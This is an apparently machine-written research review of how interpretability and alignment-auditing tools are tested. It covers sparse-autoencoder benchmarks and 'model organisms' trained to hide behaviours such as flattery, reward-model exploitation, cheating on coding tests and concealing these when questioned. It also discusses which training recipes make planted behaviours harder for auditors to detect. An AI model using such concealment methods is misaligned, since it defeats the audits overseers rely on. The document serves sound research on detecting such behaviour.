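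Whether a test appears valid can depend heavily on the generator, so evidence from a real model matters more. On Gemma-2, with 500 features disabled, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as autoencoder training continued. Unless training made the autoencoders worse, the tests were measuring something other than quality. Chanin recommends against using either test.

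The remaining tests don't reliably distinguish similar methods. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. On several tests, the best variant differed for each seed. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for the four similar variants. Most published improvements are differences between similar designs like these. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

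### Controls with nothing to find

Another way to check a score is to apply it where it should be low. In one widely used scoring method, a language model labels a feature from the texts that activate it, and a second model is tested on whether it can use the label to predict where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that metrics of this kind do not separate trained networks from networks with random weights.

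A likely reason is that, as in the film-review demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a feature may respond to a recognisable word and earn an accurate label even in a random network. The label fits the texts but is no evidence that the network learned anything. A high score on a trained network is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the score on a random one.

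Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the features. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated labelling, sparse probing and edits to the model's behaviour. Sparse probing best tracked the true features in Chanin's synthetic comparison, so it may still be useful for ranking trained autoencoders. But without a random baseline, a high score does not show that training found features the network uses.

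## Testing auditing tools on language models trained to have hidden behaviours

Companies that release language models want to know whether a model has harmful habits that ordinary testing missed. The search for such habits is called an *alignment audit*. An auditor has to find out what the model does and when, but doesn't need a complete circuit. To test auditing tools, researchers train models to have a chosen behaviour, which makes them *model organisms*, and count how often a tool helps an investigator identify that behaviour.

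### Planting a behaviour and scoring the search

Suppose a tester wants a model that gives bad advice about cakes, such as baking them at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tester usually *fine-tunes* a finished chat model, which means training it a little further on new data. Three kinds of data are common.

- *Example conversations* show an assistant giving the bad advice, and the model learns to imitate them.
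- *Synthetic documents*, such as invented news articles, describe the behaviour or take the false claim for granted.
- *Preference pairs* contain two answers to the same question, one recommending 450°F and the other 350°F. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to favour the answer that the tester marked as better.

The tester then gives the model and a tool to an investigator, now usually another language model, that has not been given a description of the hidden behaviour. The investigator proposes a description, and a judge model marks it against the correct answer.

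The score means little without a *black-box baseline*, the score of an investigator who can send the model text and read its replies but cannot see its internal activity. If that investigator could expose the behaviour by asking a few questions about baking, success with a tool doesn't show that the tool revealed anything inside the network.

### Image triggers and a blind audit

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early public test on an image classifier with 16 planted *trojans*, faults that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network classify the picture as a cicada. For 12 of the trojans, entrants' methods produced pictures or captions, and 100 people used them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. The best earlier method had reached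 49 per cent, and one entry beat it.

The organisers kept the other four triggers secret, and two of the five entries identified all of them: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Triggers that changed a picture's style, for instance by giving it the texture of wood grain, remained hard to find. The style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time and the secret objects only 18 to 40 per cent, so a more reliable fault is not always easier to identify.

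Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. An auditor may have no clean version of a new model to compare it with.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game on a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator, since it can start afresh as often as needed.

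### What access to internals added in AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models used in most tests of circuits.

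Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training a model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour appeared. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The milder concealment training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised answers that did.

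The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
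| Prefilling the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. One of them, text completion, gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The helper writes many varied openings, which the investigator seldom did on its own. Without the helper, the investigator didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

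How much the five tools that use internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. After the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Testing only the first of these groups would have suggested that access to internals generally helps.

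The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 of the models with milder concealment training, and the success rates include those models, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

The training data also favoured the winning tool, text completion with the helper. It succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs in the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models. Asking a model to continue a document suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents, much as IHDP's equations suited methods that subtract two curves.

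A tool can also produce relevant evidence that the investigator fails to use. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead.

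In other cases the evidence was enough to identify the behaviour. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders. Text completion and prefilling with the helper each succeeded in 15, so access to the model's internals was not essential.

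### Predicting a model that gives false explanations

A judge in AuditBench has to decide whether a guess is close enough to the planted behaviour. *Pando* avoids this judgement by scoring predictions. It uses 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. For example, a model might approve a risky request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each case lists ten fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. The investigator sees the model's answers to ten cases, sometimes with a tool's output on the same cases, and predicts its answers to 90 others.

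The designers also controlled what the models said about their own rules. They trained a third of the models to explain the true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to explain a false rule that used entirely different fields. The investigator could get an explanation by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

The paper proves a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten answered cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $A$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

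$$0\le A(D,V,W)-A(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond the information the investigator already has. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool cannot help.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. *Relevance patching* is a refined way of using gradients to score how much each field affects the answer.

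| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Knowing that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

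When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked best. Otherwise, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools that use the models' internals did not reliably beat the baseline.

The last row gives the results for a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them. Without access to the network's internals, the program did about as well as plain gradients and, when explanations were false, almost as well as relevance patching. In this test, access to internals helped little more than knowing what kind of rule to look for.

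Accuracy understates how much relevance patching revealed, because an investigator can identify the right fields and still get the thresholds wrong. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4 per cent on naming the fields, compared with 61.6 per cent for the baseline.

The designers also examined why most tools failed. The *logit lens* converts a layer's activity into the words the model would favour if that layer were its last. Its scores mostly reflected what the model was reading. Almost half of their variation depended on which field was being scored, and only about 2 per cent on whether the rule used that field. Relevance patching reflected what affected the model's decision, and whether the rule used the field accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its scores.

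These rules are simple, the model is small, and every relevant field appears by name in the input. The designers argue, much as the 2016 organisers did, that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can make a behaviour unusually easy to read from a network's activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference in activity:

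$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}-h^{\text{original}}_{ij}\big).$$

For a model trained on false baking facts, this average translated into words such as "culinary". It should have contained little about cakes if fine-tuning had changed only what the model says about them. Adding a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's activity as it wrote, a form of *steering*, made it produce text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

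The researchers tested 33 model organisms from four families. An investigator with these results and five chances to query each model identified at least the general subject of training for 91 per cent of them. A black-box investigator with 50 queries did so for 39 per cent. For more detailed descriptions, the rates were 30 and 1 per cent respectively.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always representing baking, whatever it is reading. To test this, they removed the average difference from the activity of three fine-tuned models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

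Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that depends on such traces could therefore do very well on model organisms but find nothing in a model that learned an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. When there was as much unrelated text as original data, the investigator's average score was no longer higher than the score given for identifying the subject. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, so a tester who hides the traces this way may also weaken the behaviour.

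Minder and colleagues still defend using model organisms to evaluate tools, if researchers build harder and more realistic ones. Other researchers have since diluted the data they use to train model organisms. In *Activation Oracles*, for example, ordinary chat makes up 90 per cent of the fine-tuning data for two of the three kinds of secret-keeping model.

### Asking another model to read the activity

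An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers reserve a few positions next to the question in the oracle's prompt. They rescale the other model's activation vectors to match the size of the oracle's own activations at those positions, then add them there. The oracle learns from about a million examples, whose tasks include answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and using a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it.

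One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. In a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also did at least as well as the best black-box method, which had the model finish a user's message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

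The researchers knew what kind of secret each model had and asked about it directly. They wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't know whether to ask about a secret word, a bias or a false belief will probably get lower scores.

Another difficulty, raised in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as anyone who had read it could. Unlike a test about something the model has just read, the secret-word test guards against this, because the word never appears in the text.

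### One behaviour planted in seven ways

AuditBench showed that a tool's success can depend on how the tester trained the model, but some training methods may have produced stronger behaviour than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the behaviour's strength constant across training methods. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

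They used seven training recipes. Six fine-tune a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated training*, goes back to an earlier stage and repeats the model's original preference training with some examples altered or added. These examples made up less than 2.5 per cent of about 378,000 pairs, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else it learned at that stage.

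There are 61 models in total. Of these, 42 cover every combination of three behaviours, seven recipes and two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and the other five are trained to have the submarine behaviour using data from a different source.

Szablewski and colleagues measured the strength of a behaviour by how often it appeared in answers to 435 relevant prompts, such as questions about food. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the recipes produced the behaviour at similar rates. In the OLMo models, the submarine behaviour appeared in about 75 to 81 per cent of answers and the cake behaviour in 23 to 31 per cent. They also checked that the behaviours were rare elsewhere and that ordinary replies to unrelated prompts did not reveal them. The document-trained submarine models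 failed the second check, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

The matching was looser for Italian food. The behaviour appeared in 9.2 per cent of answers from one OLMo model and 14.5 per cent from another. The untrained model already showed it in 3 per cent, so training added almost twice as much in the second model (11.5 points) as in the first (6.2 points).

The researchers then applied four tools, mainly to the difference in activity between each model and an earlier version of it.

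- Activation oracles described the difference in words. An investigator who did not know the behaviour read the descriptions and guessed it.
- For steering, they added the difference to the model's activity while it wrote. An investigator compared the results with normal replies.
- The logit lens converted the difference into likely words, and a judge who knew the behaviour measured how much probability fell on related ones.
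- The *Jacobian lens* works like the logit lens but corrects for the way a network's representations change between layers, which makes it more useful in early layers.

The judge scoring the two lenses knows what to look for, so the scores show that evidence of the hidden behaviour is present, but not that an auditor would recognise it.

The OLMo submarine models show how much the training recipe can matter. The table gives the share of answers with the behaviour and the average probability the logit lens assigned to related words in the last two of the network's 16 layers.

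| Recipe | Answers with the behaviour | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the model trained on conversations alone scores about 20 times as high as the integrated model, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the conversation-only model has the lowest score of the five. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is easier to read, depending on which of these layers they checked.

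Changing the order of the training data hardly affected the scores, so luck in training does not seem to explain such differences. However, the researchers checked this only on the cake models, which were hard to read anyway. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic examples were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones, even though the behaviour was about equally strong in both. Changing the base model also sometimes changed how the recipes ranked.

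Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they kept the number of behaviour examples fixed and let the behaviour weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the behaviour was as strong as it was without mixing. The OLMo cake model trained on preference pairs needed 13,504 examples with mixing, including the unrelated ones, and 2,688 without, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many examples of the behaviour. The extra examples may have restored some of the traces that mixing removed.

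### Harder to read, and perhaps more realistic

Models made with integrated training usually had the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. On average, the oracle investigator identified the behaviour in 10.8 per cent of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1 per cent across all the directly trained models. With the logit lens, however, integrated training did not make the Italian food behaviour harder to find.

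The researchers also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Each teacher was either made with one of the seven recipes or prompted to show the behaviour. Each student started from the base model its teacher did not use. This avoided a known effect in which a student with the same base as its teacher picks up the teacher's preferences from apparently unrelated data.

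Students of trained teachers were much harder to interpret than directly trained models, and their average oracle score was 16.3 per cent. The teacher's training strongly affected the results.

| Teacher's training | Average oracle score for its students |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, including integrated training | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Conversations | 28.9% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves a readable trace, whereas a student learns the behaviour from answers in its teacher's normal style. That is plausible, but students whose teachers had only been given instructions were among the easier ones to read. Those teachers also showed the behaviour more often where it didn't belong, so their students are not a clean test of the explanation.

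Distillation needs much less computing power than integrated training. Integrated training took about four hours on four powerful processors for each model, while an ordinary fine-tune took about half an hour on one. The researchers recommend distillation as a source of hard test cases, but a low score does not make a model organism realistic. Integrated training is arguably more realistic because it resembles how a model might acquire a behaviour during normal development. Nobody has measured how readable naturally acquired behaviours are, so testers can't tell which training method comes closest to them.

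The tools also compared each model with an earlier version of it, which an outside auditor may not have. Without that comparison, the oracle and logit lens scores were generally lower, and the oracle's scores on the Italian food models no longer varied much between recipes.

The study's models have only about a billion parameters and its behaviours are harmless, so its scores may not apply to deception in a large model. AuditBench partly addresses this by using a model about 70 times as large and more worrying behaviours. It also found that results depended heavily on the training recipe. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviours across AuditBench's models, so some of the differences they found may come from how often each model showed its behaviour.

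## What carries over to interpretability, and how to design a test

In both fields, the people who build test cases influence which methods do well on them, usually unintentionally. IHDP's outcome equations suited methods that subtract two curves, the 2016 generator's yes-or-no variables suited trees, InterpBench's swaps suited ACDC, and the document-trained models of Sheshadri and colleagues suited text completion. A method can score well because it shares an assumption with the generator, and we can't tell from the score whether real cases satisfy that assumption.

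Public tests in both fields also encourage researchers to tune their methods to the test. *Pando* gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve an auditing tool. The agent tried 78 versions and could score them only on models that decide whether to buy a car. The final version beat relevance patching, the best existing tool, by 2.0 percentage points in accuracy on those models and by 1.4 on models that make other kinds of decision. Its lead in naming the right fields fell from 4.9 points to 3.0. The accuracy gains are mostly within the margin of error, but nothing suggests that they depended entirely on car purchases. However, all the models had the same base model, the same ten-field format and the same kind of rule, so the experiment could not detect tuning to *Pando* itself.

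### What rerunning a network can settle

A researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one component changed, whereas a school can never see Ana's year both with and without tutoring. Rerunning the network requires neither an assumption like ignorability nor a model trained specially for a test. Interpretability researchers can therefore measure some effects directly where causal inference researchers would need an experiment or a simulation.

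The measured effect of a component depends on what the researcher replaces it with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect was similar on ten new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the model's preference, because those values were nearly the same whatever the question. The neurons therefore could not have carried the information about which city to choose, although the zeroing results alone might suggest that they did.

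Both measurements are correct, but they capture different effects. Zeroing the signal shows that the model depends on it, while swapping it shows that it carries little information about the particular question. A researcher who reports only that the neurons "matter" has not said which effect they measured, much as a causal study can leave its estimand unclear.

Interventions also don't show whether other components could have done the same job. Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. He selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone, where the answer is France. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models, this kind of swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and swapping random neurons never did.

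Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the model's preferred answer. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could correctly report that it changes the answer, but would be wrong to call it the place where the model stores the country. Activity from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

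### When several explanations fit one network

The average effect of tutoring on the treated pupils is 8, and no other number is correct. An explanation of a network may have no such unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is true. There are many ways to compute it, including

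$$(a\text{ or }b)\text{ and not }(a\text{ and }b),\qquad (a\text{ and not }b)\text{ or }(b\text{ and not }a).$$

These two recipes give the same output for every input but calculate different intermediate values. A mechanistic explanation should identify which recipe the network uses and where each step happens.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly when run alone. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

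They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match if swapping their activity between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on this intervention test did not show which algorithm the network used.

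No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The number of matches also depends on how freely a researcher may translate a network's activity into an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports that language models with random weights got a perfect intervention score on a task of completing sentences with names. Those models could not do the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm. The proof does not apply if the translation has to be linear, but then the test assumes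 that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts a similar worry that philosophers raised decades ago, that almost any physical system implements any computation if people may map its states to symbols however they like.

Toy networks may be unusual, and Méloux and colleagues accept that theirs differ greatly from language models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same problem in large models. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same output, and a small difference in output does not change the network's answer. This argument proves that such circuits exist, but it does not show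 that the usual search methods would find them.

Another reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, varying only how common the copied words were in the models' training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare words also worked with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues also trained six small networks to use different components for two rules, and the tests detected that difference.

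In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 Small on the task with names. He ran thousands of combinations of settings from published software and converted each resulting circuit into a short claim about its size and main layers. Two combinations gave different claims 73 per cent of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Among circuits of equal size, claims about layers alone still differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits' agreement in function was also barely better than chance, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

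These results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, while Mahale varied it along with the way he disabled components and the score. Some of his settings may also have produced poor circuits. Three of his four scores rejected 63 to 78 per cent of the combinations, so more than half of the surviving circuits came from the fourth. Low edge overlap therefore does not show whether two circuits represent different mechanisms. To find out, a researcher has to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

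Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour or helps to control it. This view is reasonable for an auditor who only wants to know what a model will do. It is riskier for an engineer who disables a circuit to remove a behaviour, because another set of components may be able to produce the same behaviour.

Testers can reduce the ambiguity by requiring explanations to hold under more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding interventions can rule out some explanations, while removing them never can. If several explanations hold under every intervention a tester has declared relevant, the method should return all of them. Accepting only one would penalise correct answers, as happened with the attribution method that traced a loan decision to the repayment.

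### Whether planted behaviours are easy cases

Pando argues, as the 2016 organisers did, that a method that fails on easy cases is unlikely to work on harder ones. For auditing, this argument holds only if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. Nobody has shown that they are, and two studies give reasons to doubt it.

Szablewski and colleagues found distilled models much harder to read than directly trained ones whose behaviours were about equally strong. Natural behaviours could be easier to read than those in the distilled models, so a method that fails on distilled models might still work in practice. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, but have not tested this.

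Training can also damage a model in ways that obscure the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their conversational quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the base model's, and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. When the researchers retrained the models on the same decision rules with preference pairs, most of the lost quality returned. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help recover its rule.

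The logit lens was one of the tools that failed in Pando, so damage to the models may have contributed. The correlation does not show that the logit lens would beat the black-box baseline on undamaged models. The effect of damage also varied. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to have biases about patients' gender, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models with better conversational quality.

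A failed test is therefore most informative when the tester knows why the tool failed and has reason to expect the same problem in natural cases. Pando found that the logit lens mostly reflected the model's input, which is a better reason for pessimism about the tool than its low accuracy. But that finding came from the original, damaged models, so somebody should repeat the analysis on the retrained ones.

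### Setting up a fairer competition

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a tool helps an investigator find unwanted behaviours in language models. The tester should fix the estimand before anyone builds a model. A suitable one is the gain

$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{chat and tool})-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{chat alone}),$$

where "correct" means that the investigator's description matches the behaviour under a published marking rule. The investigator, the time allowed and the number of questions should be the same in both conditions. Without a fixed estimand, researchers may use the data to answer other questions, as they did when they scored estimates for individuals on data from a competition about average effects.

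The chat-only condition is the black-box baseline. It should include text completion, prefilled answers and a helper model that writes prompts, because the most successful tools in AuditBench were of this kind.

The people who build the models should not enter the competition, and entrants should submit a finished program without seeing scores on the final models. The 2016 organisers followed both rules, but two organisers of the 2025 circuit contest also belonged to a competing team. Entrants should still get a few practice models to check that their programs run. Some ChatGPT scripts crashed on the 2016 data, and a crash like that is little evidence about the method.

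#### Several generators, some kept secret

A generator here is the combination of base model, training method and data source used to make test models. The tester should publish a few generators for practice and keep others secret for the final scoring. New models from a published generator are not enough, because they share that generator's quirks, just as new datasets from the 2016 generator would.

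The number of generators matters more than the total number of models. Suppose a tool's average gain varies between generators with a standard deviation of $s_g$, and its gain on individual models from the same generator varies with a standard deviation of $s_d$. With $G$ generators and $n$ models from each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_g^2}{G}+\frac{s_d^2}{Gn}}.$$

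The table uses invented values of $s_g=0.10$ and $s_d=0.20$.

| Generators | Models from each | Total models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 0.031 |

Testing 3,000 models instead of 300 from the same three generators hardly improves the estimate. Sixty models from 12 generators give a more precise estimate than 3,000 from three. A tester who treated the 300 models as independent, despite their shared generators, would report a standard error of about 0.013, less than a quarter of the correct figure for three generators.

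The practical difference is larger than the table suggests, because the tester has to estimate the variation between generators from the results. With three generators and 300 models, a 95 per cent interval would typically extend about 0.25 on either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.07 with 12 generators. The tester could probably tell a tool that raised the success rate by 10 percentage points from a useless one if there were 12 generators, but not if there were three.

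The formula assumes that the generators are independent samples of the ways a behaviour could arise. Twelve small variations on one training recipe would not meet this assumption. A better set would use several base models and produce the behaviour through conversations, documents, preference pairs, integrated training and distillation.

The tester should also report the gain separately for each generator. Suppose tool A raises the success rate by 30 points on four generators that use documents and lowers it by 5 points on eight others, while tool B raises it by about 7 points on all 12. Their average gains are the same, but an auditor whose model did not learn its behaviour from documents should choose B. Similarly, a few extreme runs determined the ranking in the IHDP benchmark, but the average over 100 runs did not show this.

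#### Equal strength and useful controls

Each behaviour should be about equally common in the models from different generators. Otherwise, a tool may seem to work better on one generator's models only because the behaviour appears more often in them. Szablewski and colleagues matched how common each behaviour was, but at only one level per behaviour. They suggest training each set of models at several levels to show how common a behaviour has to be before a tool can find it.

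The tester should compare every model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning with those of its base model, and repair or exclude any that training has badly damaged. Wang and colleagues found that averaging a trained model's weights with the base model's can repair some of the damage. For one of their medical models, an average weighted 80 per cent towards the trained model gave biased answers about as often as the fully trained model did. As the trained model's share fell, medical accuracy and reasoning style moved closer to the base model's.

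Auditing tools also need a baseline that uses only artefacts, as sorting by variance did for causal graphs. This could be a program given only the average change in activity on unrelated text, a signal that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes. If a tool does no better than this program, its score is weak evidence that it would find a behaviour in a model without such traces.

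The tester also needs models with nothing to find, made by applying the same recipes to harmless data. AuditBench allowed ten guesses, with no penalty for false accusations. Clean models would expose a tool that always reports finding something. Szablewski and colleagues used another control, which needs no extra models. They scored each behaviour's results against the descriptions of the other behaviours to measure how often the judge finds a false match.

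Entrants should state how confident they are in each description, because several accurate methods in 2016 gave misleading uncertainty intervals. One way to score a stated probability $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the description is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A tool that is right 40 per cent of the time averages 0.49 if it always reports 90 per cent confidence, and 0.24 if it always reports 40 per cent. An auditor who sees 90 per cent might mistake the tool's findings for conclusions, when they are only reliable enough to use as leads to investigate.

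To adapt the test to circuits, the tester would have to declare which interventions count, how complicated a translation between network and algorithm may be, and what makes two explanations equivalent. Entrants could then submit a set of explanations, with a penalty for any that the declared interventions rule out.

#### Comparing the results with natural behaviours

Adding more generators cannot show whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones, because every model would still have been trained for the competition. The final part of the test therefore needs behaviours that nobody planted and that the tester can confirm without the tools under test. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, for example, a black square influenced an unmodified model's answers.

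Yavuz's two-step questions suggest another source. The three models answered almost all of the individual steps correctly, but only a little over half of the combined questions. A typical mistake was answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Nobody trained the models to stop halfway, and a tester can confirm this behavior by asking for each step separately.

A competition could probably include only a modest number of such cases. With 20 natural behaviours, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar tools, but precise enough to identify a tool that finds most planted behaviours and almost no natural ones. Randomised experiments provide a similar check in causal inference.

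Selecting natural cases also biases the test towards the black-box baseline, because testers can include only behaviours that somebody has already found and confirmed, usually by questioning the model. To reduce this bias, testers could choose behaviours that took thousands of questions to discover and allow each investigator only a few dozen. The test would still omit behaviours that questioning has never revealed, which are the ones for which auditors most need tools that read a network's internals.
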